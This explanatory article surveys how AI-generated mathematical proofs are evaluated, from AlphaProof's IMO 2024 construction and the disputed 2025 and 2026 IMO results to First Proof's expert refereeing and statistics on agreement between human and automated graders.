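Contestants had to show that there is a limit to how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function, and find the smallest limit. The easiest examples, f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, always give 0, so it is tempting to guess that the answer is 1. AlphaProof found a function that rules this out:

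f(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. Checking it is easier if x is written as m − a, where m is x rounded up and a is at least 0 but less than 1. Then f(x) = m + a. In other words, f reflects x to the other side of the whole number m.

Let y = n − b in the same way, so that f(y) = n + b. If a is at least as large as b, then x + f(y) = m + n − (a − b), and reflecting it gives m + n + (a − b). This equals f(x) + y, so the first equation holds. If b is larger than a, the same calculation with x and y exchanged gives the second equation, so one of the two always holds, as the problem requires.

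If r is a whole number, then f(r) = r and f(−r) = −r, and the sum is 0. If r = 1/2, then f(r) = 3/2 and f(−r) = 1/2, and the sum is 2. The sum is also 2 for every other r that is not a whole number. If r = m − a, then −r rounds up to 1 − m, so f(−r) = 2 − m − a. Adding f(r) = m + a gives 2.

The limit must therefore be at least 2. To complete the solution, AlphaProof also had to prove that no function of this kind produces a third value. Gowers said it was very impressive that a program could come up with such a non-obvious construction, and that this was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. The function looks strange until one thinks of it as a reflection, but a reader can check it in a few lines, as with the constructions from program search.

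### 2025: two scores of 35

A year later, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google wrote prose proofs for five of the six problems. Both companies reported 35 points, just enough for gold, but they arranged the marking differently.

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. Its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said the model worked under the same rules as the contestants. It had two sessions of four and a half hours, read the official problems and had no tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists marked the proofs independently of one another, as members of the Lean community noted that day in the discussion *openai claiming gold medal results* (Jiang, 2025). The medallists did not have the official marking scheme.

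Google DeepMind (2025) announced its result two days later. In the announcement, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said the IMO's graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Google's model, like OpenAI's, worked within the time limit and in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems into formal language this time.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in a post copied to the programmer Simon Willison's weblog that IMO coordinators and experts had officially graded and certified Google's results. He added that Google had waited to announce them because the IMO board had asked all the AI companies to let the students receive recognition first. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his company had spoken to a board member before its announcement and had waited until after the closing ceremony, as requested.

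Some IMO graders were unhappy with the AI companies. One volunteer grader recalls in *IMO 2025* (2025) that the first company announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the celebration dinner afterward, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot. The grader considers claims of "official" grading misrepresentations at best, because a couple of coordinators giving an opinion over dinner is not the same as marking that everyone responsible for the problems has endorsed.

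This complaint does not show how Google's solutions were marked. Dolinar's confirmation is considerably stronger evidence than a coordinator's opinion at a party, and Google may have had a more formal arrangement. But the public statements do not make clear how the marking was done, including how many coordinators read each proof and whether anyone filled the role that a team leader has for students.

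OpenAI's graders had excellent credentials, but the company had chosen them, and without the marking scheme they could not know how many points the official markers would deduct for a small gap. Losing one point would have lowered the result from gold to silver. These are fair objections to calling the result a gold medal, although they matter less to whether the proofs are correct. OpenAI put its proofs online on the day of the announcement, and Google also published its own, so anyone who doubted a score could check the proofs for gaps.

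Readers who checked some of OpenAI's proofs found them oddly worded and sometimes repetitive, but they seemed complete. If all five proofs are complete, they would lose no marks under a marking scheme, so the two ways of marking should give the same scores. Both resulted in a 7 for each of five problems and a 0 for Problem 6.

### What a mark could not certify

The published proofs did not show how the companies had produced them. In a statement that July, Dolinar welcomed the progress but said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods or confirm how much computing they had used, whether any person had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced. He added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produces it.

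The IMO controls these things for students by having them work in a supervised room. It also publishes every student's scores, including zeros, while a company that did badly could keep quiet. The volunteer grader wanted someone outside the companies to set the conditions and publish them in advance. When AI companies were about to take part in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a member of its committee cited the IMO's experience as a warning, according to the IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025).

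One unknown was how many attempts a model had made at each problem, which a marker cannot tell from the single script handed in. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* points out that models often write several solutions and submit the strongest. A contestant can also abandon a bad idea, but has to do all the work alone and within the time limit.

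*MathArena* (2025) tests publicly available models on new competition problems, before the solutions can get into their training data, and publishes the models' answers. The best models did better than 99% of human participants across its competitions, but they all scored below 40% on the proofs of the 2025 IMO.

Sources disagree on whether any of these models solved a problem. Scientific American reported that none had produced a completely correct solution. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with one if its best of four attempts is counted, and Evan Chen says that Problem 3 was the only problem any public model solved consistently. The last two accounts are consistent with each other and more specific, so they are probably right. The disagreement shows why a score should be reported with the rule for choosing attempts. For example, a model that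 scores 7, 0, 0 and 7 in four attempts at the same problem has an average of 3.5 and a best score of 7.

Two other companies avoided some of these arguments by using formal proofs. ByteDance's Seed-Prover received 30 points, enough for silver, with four complete solutions and 2 points for partial progress on a fifth problem, which it fully proved after the deadline. A formal system can therefore earn partial credit if markers are willing to look at unfinished work. Harmonic, an American start-up, published Lean proofs for five problems from its system Aristotle. Anyone could check these proofs in Lean without trusting the company's choice of markers, although a person still had to check that the formal statements matched the problems.

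The 2025 scores would not have been very informative even with perfect marking. Epoch AI argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while Problem 6 was much harder than any they had solved, so the scores gave little information about progress between those two levels of difficulty. Evan Chen noticed the same gap among the students, 45 of whom tied on exactly 35 points. He was impressed by how much language models had improved in a year, but thought comparing their medals with people's was more distracting than helpful, and advised his readers to look at the problems and solutions themselves.

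### 2026: two perfect scores

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the IMO in Shanghai. Only seven human contestants got the same score.

This time the companies followed a set procedure. The news agency AFP reported that they received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu, a social media company also known as RedNote, said it had sent its solutions to the IMO's organizers for marking and that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), gives more detail. After each day's exam, the teams received that day's problems in English. The model read them and wrote its proofs while staff only kept the system running, and the team handed in a PDF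 by the deadline. IMO markers from several countries then assessed the proofs by the official standard.

Huawei's evidence is a quote from Dolinar congratulating the company on a perfect score of 42 points. The quote appears in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), which carries Huawei's announcement and also says that the IMO specially invited the company to take part.

Official markers therefore seem to have scored both entries, but most of what the public knows about the procedure still comes from the companies, and neither AFP's report nor Huawei's announcement names any markers. The marking also could not resolve all the concerns Dolinar had the year before. An IMO marker can confirm that a PDF contains six complete proofs, but would need access to the company's computers to confirm that no human intervened.

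The entries were also more specialized than the headlines suggested. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes Huawei's entry as an agent built for competitions that could use tools to do symbolic calculations and draw geometric figures.

Xiaohongshu's system, dots-note-3.0, worked in ordinary language without Lean, but it could run Python programs. According to 机器之心's *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), it wrote several candidate proofs, looked for missing conditions and unjustified steps, and then revised and combined the proofs. It could repeat this cycle many times before the team submitted a proof, so the official markers were reading work that an automated grader had already criticized.

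Dots-note-3.0 took an unexpected route in its proof for Problem 3, which was about a game in which one player cuts up pieces of wood. According to Wang Qiantong, a gold medallist in China's national olympiad quoted by 机器之心, contestants would normally turn the problem into a question about whether a network is connected. Dots-note-3.0 instead chose a series of pieces that shrink by a fixed factor, and used induction to show that the other player could never lose more than a certain total length to the cuts. The markers gave the proof 7 points, so the system evidently lost no marks for using an unfamiliar method. This is only one case, and we can't tell from the public score whether the markers needed longer to read the proof.

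DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* attributes Xiaohongshu's perfect score of 42 points to a separate branch of the dots3-note Preview model, running inside software that the company had built to generate, check and improve its proofs. Some reports wrongly credited the score to the version that Xiaohongshu released on 14 August. People who later wanted to try the winning system could not get it by downloading that version.

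Perfect scores may have been more common among AI systems than the two announcements suggested. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four leading systems and said on LinkedIn that all of them scored a perfect 42. AFP reported his test but did not say who marked the solutions. If he is right, the IMO can no longer rank the strongest systems, however carefully its coordinators mark their solutions.

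## Refereeing research-level proofs without knowing their author

Olympiad coordinators mark against a scheme agreed in advance, but a referee for a mathematics journal has only the manuscript and must decide whether the journal should publish it, send it back for repairs or reject it. In June 2026 the First Proof project had AI-generated proofs reviewed in this way. It had given its first ten questions to companies and the public in February, without formal grading. For the second round, the organizers gave ten new problems to four AI systems and sent the solutions to 30 expert referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). According to Nature, no earlier test had combined research-level problems absent from the training data with formal grading by mathematicians.

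### How the organizers ran the test

The organizers asked mathematicians for problems they had solved but not published, with a proof of at most eight pages that needed some nonstandard insight. Contributors wrote down in advance how new their argument was and how hard they thought the problem was. One expert refereed each human solution.

In late April the contributors tried their problems on several public models, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organizers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the remaining ten. Because the set contains only problems that somewhat weaker systems had failed to solve, a pass rate on it is probably lower than it would be on an unfiltered sample.

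The organizers ran the four systems themselves, so they knew that nobody had helped the systems. Each system received all ten problems and had 24 hours. One entry was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a language model many times to plan, write and check a proof. ProofCouncil came from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil and Moonshot also relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

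There were 39 solutions to referee, because repeated errors from OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil with no answer to Problem 6. The organizers gave each solution an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and assigned it to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to make their own judgments. An editorial board then read the reports and decided on one verdict for each solution.

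### The four verdicts

The verdicts resemble those of a journal:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreement is about style.
- Minor revisions: there are a few errors, which an author could readily correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but carrying it out properly would take significant further work.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. For a solution with a mathematical error or gap, the organizers told them to imagine handing it to a mathematician who knew the field. The revisions were minor if the referee would trust that person's correction without seeing it, and major if the referee would want to check it.

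The faulty argument that the product of four consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 8 would get minor revisions under this rule, because it needs only one extra remark about the two even numbers, which no referee would ask to see. A one-line gap can still require major revisions if nobody is sure what the line should be.

The organizers added that a correct and comprehensible solution should get at least minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. They counted the top two verdicts as a pass, so a pass means that the mathematics is right or very nearly so, not that a journal would take the paper. Moonshot's solution to Problem 7 passed although its referees agreed that it fell short of publication standards. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, also warn against reading "minor revisions" as "ready to publish". Nine of them had worked on Moonshot,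 and four of its five passes came from that verdict.

### What passed, and at what price

According to the report, the editorial board judged 5 solutions flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The best verdict on Problems 8 and 10 was major revisions, and the board rejected all four attempts at Problem 4, which is in metric geometry.

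| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 (estimated) |

Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" correct answers. The uncertainty presumably comes from Problem 6. The organizers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed that problem too, because it had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem and ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6 was essentially flawless. Momus also had technical trouble. Its team found signs that a timeout or similar fault had corrupted at least four calls to the model, so its single pass may understate its ability.

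Moonshot and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five problems, although the Moonshot run cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil, by contrast, passed Problems 3 and 5, which ChatGPT by itself had failed. Its proof for Problem 5 impressed the referees by taking a different route from the contributors'. The team's own paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), puts the cost at about $350 per problem, compared with about $12 for a single query to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

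The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor predictor of how the AI systems would do. Problem 6 took its two contributors four or five months of serious effort, and ChatGPT produced a flawless solution for $11. Larry Guth solved Problem 4 in about two weeks, working on it for a third of his time, and no system came close to solving it. The contributors to Problem 7 found their answer within a few hours, and all four systems passed it.

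According to the editors' summaries, all 19 rejected solutions had a false step, a serious gap or an argument for something other than what the problem asked, and none was rejected for its style. The summaries are the organizers' own account, but the full reports are public and make it unlikely that referees rejected a complete proof because it read strangely, though strange writing did take them longer to check.

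### Why correct proofs were hard to check

Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof with Rachel Ward, said that one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Moskowitz writes in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, an article for Harvard, that some correct solutions took a mathematician hours to decipher. Each of 39 solutions received two or three reports, for a total of 78 to 117, or about three or four per referee over the two days. A report therefore took an expert very roughly half a day, while ChatGPT could write a solution for about $12.

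Problem 6 shows how a proof can be correct and still hard to read. It starts from a tree, a network without loops, in which each vertex has a whole number as its weight. Sums and differences of vertices form a lattice, and any two of its elements a and b have a product a · b. A vertex times itself gives its weight, two neighbouring vertices give −1, and any other two vertices give 0. The problem assumes that a · a is positive for every nonzero a. A vertex is irreducible if it does not equal a + b for any nonzero a and b with a · b at least 0. The task is to prove that if exactly one vertex has a weight smaller than its number of neighbours, then some vertex is irreducible.

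For a vertex v of weight 1 this is easy. If v = a + b with a · b at least 0, then

v · v = a · a + b · b + 2(a · b),

which is at least 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, because a · a and b · b are positive whole numbers. But v · v is 1, so no such a and b exist. The general case is much harder. The contributors, Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, work with a companion object called the dual lattice. They show that the one exceptional vertex must be irreducible unless the tree has an end vertex of weight 1, which is irreducible by the short argument.

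ChatGPT's proof followed the same general strategy, but "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", as one referee put it. All three referees found it correct. The short argument above works because 1 is too small to split into two positive whole numbers, and a reader who has noticed this could rebuild the proof from memory. Without such an idea, the reader has to check each line separately and cannot tell which lines matter most. Moonshot's solution to the same problem was also essentially flawless, but a referee found its technical steps so interleaved and so poorly motivated that checking them line by line was quite difficult.

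In other fields, the referees wanted pictures that the proofs didn't include. Problem 7 is about whether a certain shape, assembled from cells, can shrink continuously to a point. All four systems found a correct counterexample, but none drew it, which a topologist would have done. Problem 2 concerns Möbius bands folded from triangles, and the referees considered diagrams necessary for following the constructions. ProofCouncil described a band of six triangles using only words and symbols. The referees were impressed with the construction, but only after they had worked out what the description meant.

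The solutions also gave detail in the wrong places. Moonshot's proof for Problem 9 justifies a step with the identity (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1, and its solution to Problem 1 proves statements that no mathematician would have bothered to prove. Srivastava, another of the organizers, told Moskowitz that the referees had noticed an unusual "texture", with plenty of citations for routine steps and less detail for the hardest ones. This makes a referee's habits less reliable, because a human author who is careful with minor steps has usually been careful with major ones too.

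One referee called a summary of the remaining strategy, halfway through ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1, misleading at best and possibly false. The technical argument did not depend on the summary, and the same referee rated the solution essentially flawless. Moonshot's solution to Problem 7 uses the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and the referees had to work out that it meant a condition from the problem statement.

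Poor writing may have kept ProofCouncil from passing Problem 10, which concerns von Neumann algebras, a kind of infinite-dimensional algebra used in analysis. One referee judged the approach correct but thought only a few specialists could understand the solution as written, and estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it. Another referee found a missing ingredient in a definition and unjustified calculations, so the prose was not the only reason for the verdict of major revisions. The contributors had guessed that a strong graduate student in the subject would need two or three weeks to find and write up the proof from scratch. The machine's draft would therefore have saved some work, though less than one might expect from a correct approach.

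### The dispute over Problem 8

Problem 8 is about matroids, which are abstract records of which collections of vectors, or of similar objects, are independent. The problem assumes a symmetry that reverses the order of one structure inside a matroid, and asks whether this symmetry extends to a larger ordered collection of geometric objects. The contributors thought a good AI system would probably guess correctly that it does and construct the right map, but they gave it only a 40 to 50% chance of producing a clear and correct verification.

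ProofCouncil's solution, submission 8A, depends on a claim it presents as known. Of the two papers it cites for the claim, one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees believed the claim was probably true, but it was not in the literature and a proof would take substantial work. They spent a lot of time on it and found some ideas for a proof.

They then disagreed about whether to recommend rejection or major revisions. The organizers' rule did not help, because it separates minor revisions from major ones, and nobody would have trusted a repair here without seeing it. The definitions of the two lower verdicts did not settle it either. The missing proof certainly needed significant work, which fits major revisions, but whether the strategy was "clearly salvageable" depended on how promising the referees thought their own ideas were, which were not in the submission.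 The editors rejected the submission but gave major revisions to Moonshot's solution to the same problem, which had gaps in two of its lemmas.

Neither verdict is a pass, so the dispute did not affect the number of problems that ProofCouncil solved. A referee of ChatGPT's solution to Problem 10 also placed it between major revisions and rejection. The two referees of ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 disagreed over whether it was flawless or needed minor revisions, but both verdicts are passes. Anyone who uses the verdicts to test other graders has to decide what to do with such cases. The benchmark in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) leaves out every solution on which the referees disagreed, along with all the solutions from one system whose proofs contained too many errors.

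### What the referees knew

The animal names hid which system had written each solution, but the referees knew that all the solutions came from AI. Harvard CMSA's announcement of the meeting, *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026), describes mathematicians refereeing AI solutions blind. The referees' comments also show that they knew. One called a solution to Problem 7 the least like a mathematician's, and another praised a rival solution as the closest imitation of a mathematician's. Because the referees had no human-written solutions to judge, their reviews can't show whether they would have treated the same text more harshly or more kindly under a person's name.

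The editors, who made the final decisions, could also see which system had produced each submission. This probably mattered little, since most summaries report that the referees agreed, but an editor's view could have decided the outcome for submission 8A.

The problem authors had suggested the referees. Probably few others could have done so in fields this narrow, but the authors' colleagues may share their idea of how a problem should be solved. The referees had evidently seen the human solutions, because their reports compare the machine's ideas with them. Knowing a human solution helps a referee spot a wrong answer quickly. At least one referee was apparently the problem's own author. A referee of Problem 2 found it "pretty shocking" that Moonshot had cited other papers on the subject but not the referee's own, and the missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem.

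Ten problems are also very few for comparing systems. ProofCouncil and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both answered nine of them, and their results differed on only two, which ProofCouncil passed and ChatGPT failed. Even if the two systems were equally good, and so equally likely to win each of these two problems, ProofCouncil would win both a quarter of the time.

No mathematician took the test, so it cannot support Nature's report that the models had not matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians. People had already solved all ten problems, but only because the organizers asked for solved problems. The solvers had worked on questions in their own specialities and taken from a few hours to several months.

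### The third batch

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes another round, which the organizers ran in October 2026. The human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. Around 30 referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October, again without knowing which system had written each proof. They gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution instead of using the four verdicts.

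The new scheme also penalized wrong proofs. In June, five of the 19 rejected solutions were openly incomplete, but they got the same verdict as solutions that claimed a full proof and had a serious error. In October, the correctness score ran from −1 to 1. An incorrect proof could score below zero, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero. If a wrong proof loses a full point and a right one gains a full point, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only when the proof is more likely right than wrong.

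The results came out on 14 October. A solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5, which allows for small, easily corrected errors. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Each problem had at least one correct solution.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model, again worked from a single call per problem, and its run cost $36. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved two more problems but cost $1,888, about 52 times as much. A harness does not guarantee an improvement, though. MerLean, which combined GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone. Humanize, the first entry built on a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000, and the referees found major errors in everything it submitted, according to the First Proof (2026) press release.

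Siege, Anthropic's entry, was the only one to make much use of the option to decline problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that it declined five, and three of its five submissions were correct. Checking those submissions is a much better use of a referee's time than checking Humanize's ten failures. But the headline count of problems solved gives no credit for declining, because a declined problem and a wrong proof both add nothing to it. A developer who cares mainly about that count still has an incentive to submit everything.

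According to the press release, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. This matches the June report for OpenAI, but it implies that ProofCouncil had seven passes in June, and the report lists six. The organizers seem to have credited ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to the technical failure. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches because the problems and the scoring changed. The base models changed as well. The improvement is probably real, since the human proofs were allowed to be longer this time, but two sets of ten problems are too few to show how large it is.

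Readability improved less than correctness. ProofCouncil got full marks for exposition on only four of its ten solutions, and its average exposition score was negative on a third of all its solutions.

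## How far expert graders agree with each other

The First Proof referees mostly agreed, and their disagreements were usually between neighbouring verdicts. Each solution had too few reports to measure how often experts disagree. In other projects, experts marked hundreds or thousands of machine-written proofs, and a second expert re-marked some of them. Developers use such marks to choose between models and to train new ones, so grading mistakes can affect both the choice of model and the training.

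### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement, the share of proofs on which two graders give the same verdict, can be high even if both grade at random. Suppose two graders each pass 10% of proofs, chosen independently at random. They both pass a proof 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both fail it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so they agree on 82% of proofs.

A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

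kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. If two graders each pass 10% of proofs, chance alone would make them agree on 82% of all proofs. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Out of 100 proofs, each grader passes ten, but only five of these are the same. Kappa is low because they agree on only a third of the 15 proofs that at least one of them passed. If each grader passed half of all proofs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

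### When graders only say correct or incorrect

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains verdicts on 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. They finished in four weeks, averaging more than 400 verdicts each. Judges could decline a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, or mark a verdict as uncertain, but they did so for less than 3% of the proofs.

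A second judge graded about a tenth of the collection, and the two verdicts matched on 90.4% of those proofs. Overall, 43% of the proofs were correct. If that rate also held for the proofs graded twice, the verdicts would match 51% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.80.

Dekoninck and colleagues also estimated how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs with probability p, and their errors are independent,

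0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

which gives p of about 5%. The true figure is probably higher. A subtle error is hard for everyone to see, and when both judges miss it, the calculation counts their verdicts as agreement. The judges could also decline the most convoluted proofs, which are presumably the ones they would have disagreed about most.

The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) describes the same pattern among graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants, who agreed on about 87% of their marks for solution quality. Such disagreements are fairly easy to settle, because the judge who found the error can point to it and the other can check that step. When the teaching assistants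 disagreed with a language model, however, the model had often found a real mistake but rated it as more serious than they did, and pointing to the mistake again would not settle a disagreement about its severity.

### Finer scales and harder problems

In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write research-level problems and then grade models' answers to their own problems, without knowing which model had written which answer. The scale runs from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. To test its reliability, other mathematicians regraded answers to 43 of the questions, giving 144 pairs of grades. The two grades were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%.

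Schmitt and colleagues call agreement on this score high, with about 90% of scores within one point of each other. That is a generous standard on a four-point scale, since two graders picking scores uniformly at random would meet it 62.5% of the time. One point can also separate a complete solution from one that only makes major progress, and readers of a benchmark usually want to know which of the two a model achieved.

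The graders also answered eight yes-or-no questions about each solution. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 74.4% on whether the model had invented facts, 68.9% on whether it had shown mathematical insight and 66.7% on whether its logic was incorrect. If each grader found incorrect logic in 40% of solutions, chance agreement on that question would be 52% and kappa would be about 0.31.

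One reason may be that the categories overlap. The grading page has a space for private rules, and its sample entry counts errors about matrices as calculation errors and errors about theory as errors of logic. Another grader could reasonably classify the same bad step the opposite way. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory test, two experts who graded proofs reached a kappa of 0.57 on one set of answers and 0.52 on another. A language model's agreement with each expert was between 0.48 and 0.64, about the same as the agreement between the two experts.

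Schmitt and colleagues examined the larger disagreements and found that the second grader had sometimes wrongly failed a solution because they did not know that a result it cited existed. The team expects fewer of these errors in the benchmark's actual scores, since the people who wrote the problems know their own fields better. This is plausible, but most published scores still depend on one person's reading.

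Olympiad marks from 0 to 7 leave even more room for small differences. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) introduced ProofBench, a set of 145 competition problems, and chose the seven-point scale because a verdict of correct or incorrect gives too little information about a proof's quality. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared two experts' marks on that scale. The team planted errors, each meant to lower the mark by a particular number of points, in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. On 48 of these solutions, the experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and differed by more than two points in three cases.

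| Study | Scale | Same mark | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | correct or incorrect | 90.4% | does not apply |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 89.6% |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors planted by people | 0 to 7 | 58% | 85% |
| Ospanov and colleagues, errors planted by a model | 0 to 7 | 51% | 100% |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the graders, because the scales and problems differ. One statistic is also not enough to measure agreement, as the last two rows show. The experts gave identical marks less often when a model had planted the errors, but their marks on those proofs never differed by more than a point and were more highly correlated (0.94 instead of 0.89).

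### Paying for a third opinion

For *QEDBENCH* (2026), Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues recruited 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training and matched them to 272 university problems in their own fields. Two experts graded each problem's solutions independently whenever possible, and a third settled any disagreement. Grading about 1,300 proofs took more than 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. That is far less than the half-day that a First Proof report took, but the *QEDBENCH* problems were course and textbook problems.

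The evaluators chose from six scores between 0 and 1, and a proof passed if it got at least 0.9. A score of 0.9 meant the proof had one small oversight, such as an unexplained fact, while 0.75 meant it had a small mistake. So a proof with an unexplained step could pass or fail depending on whether an expert thought the author could have justified it.

Reconciled marks should be more accurate than either grader's original marks, but they make comparisons between human and automated graders harder to interpret. In *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), two experts graded 65 answers and then resolved their differences. The best automated graders matched the reconciled marks at least as closely as the two experts had originally matched each other. However, this comparison favors the automated graders, because the experts had corrected some of their own mistakes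 in the reconciled marks.

### How averages hide errors on single proofs

The strongest results for automated graders come from IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems that Luong, Hwang and colleagues built at Google DeepMind (*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). Human experts marked 840 solutions from 14 models on a 0 to 7 scale. An automated grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked the same solutions using a reference solution and grading guidelines. The models' average marks from the experts and from the automated grader had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones.

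A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a constant difference between them doesn't affect it. A grader that gave every model one point too many would still have a perfect correlation of 1 with the correct scores. Averaging can hide other errors too. If one of a model's proofs deserves 7 points and another deserves 0, and the grader swaps the two scores, the model's average is still 3.5.

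A rough calculation shows how large the hidden errors could be. Suppose the grader is typically 2 points off on a single proof, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with no connection between one error and the next. Averaging over 30 proofs divides the typical error by the square root of 30, which leaves about 0.37 points. By the experts' marks, the models' averages on the advanced problems ranged from 0.2 to 4.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The expected correlation between the two sets of averages is then

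1.1 / √(1.1² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.95

A grader that is typically 2 points off on each proof could therefore produce correlations like the published ones.

Luong and colleagues give the same explanation for why models did much worse at grading single proofs. In that test, each model sorted 1,000 solutions into four categories of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, choosing the experts' category 54.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 25% for guessing. The models also had no reference solution or guidelines, which made the test harder. The team recommends using its automated grader alongside human checking whenever the mark on an individual proof matters.

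In QEDBench, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. DeepSeek-V3 had the closest pass rate of the automated judges, at 72.2%, but it disagreed with the experts on about one proof in five. It failed 12.3% of the proofs they had passed and passed 39.6% of those they had failed, or about 83 false rejections and 128 false acceptances per 1,000 proofs. These errors largely cancel out in the pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the strongest judge overall, still passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed.

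Such errors are tolerable when comparing two very different models, but they matter more when the models are close. In the rough calculation above, the difference between two models' averages would typically be off by about half a point, or 7% of the maximum score. The experts gave o3, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores between 17.6% and 20.5% on the advanced problems, so a grader with errors of that size could have ranked them in almost any order.

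### Choosing proofs and training models with grades

Averaging cannot help a system that writes several proofs and submits one, because it needs a grade for each. Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then choose one, and human judges checked the choices. A randomly chosen proof was correct 26% of the time. This rose to 36% when o4-mini graded each proof separately and picked one with the best grade, and to 47% when it compared the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament. Comparing two attempts at the same problem seems easier for a model than deciding whether one attempt is good enough.

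In a separate test of four models, three were least accurate when judging their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict on 79.4% of its own proofs and 91.6% of o3's.

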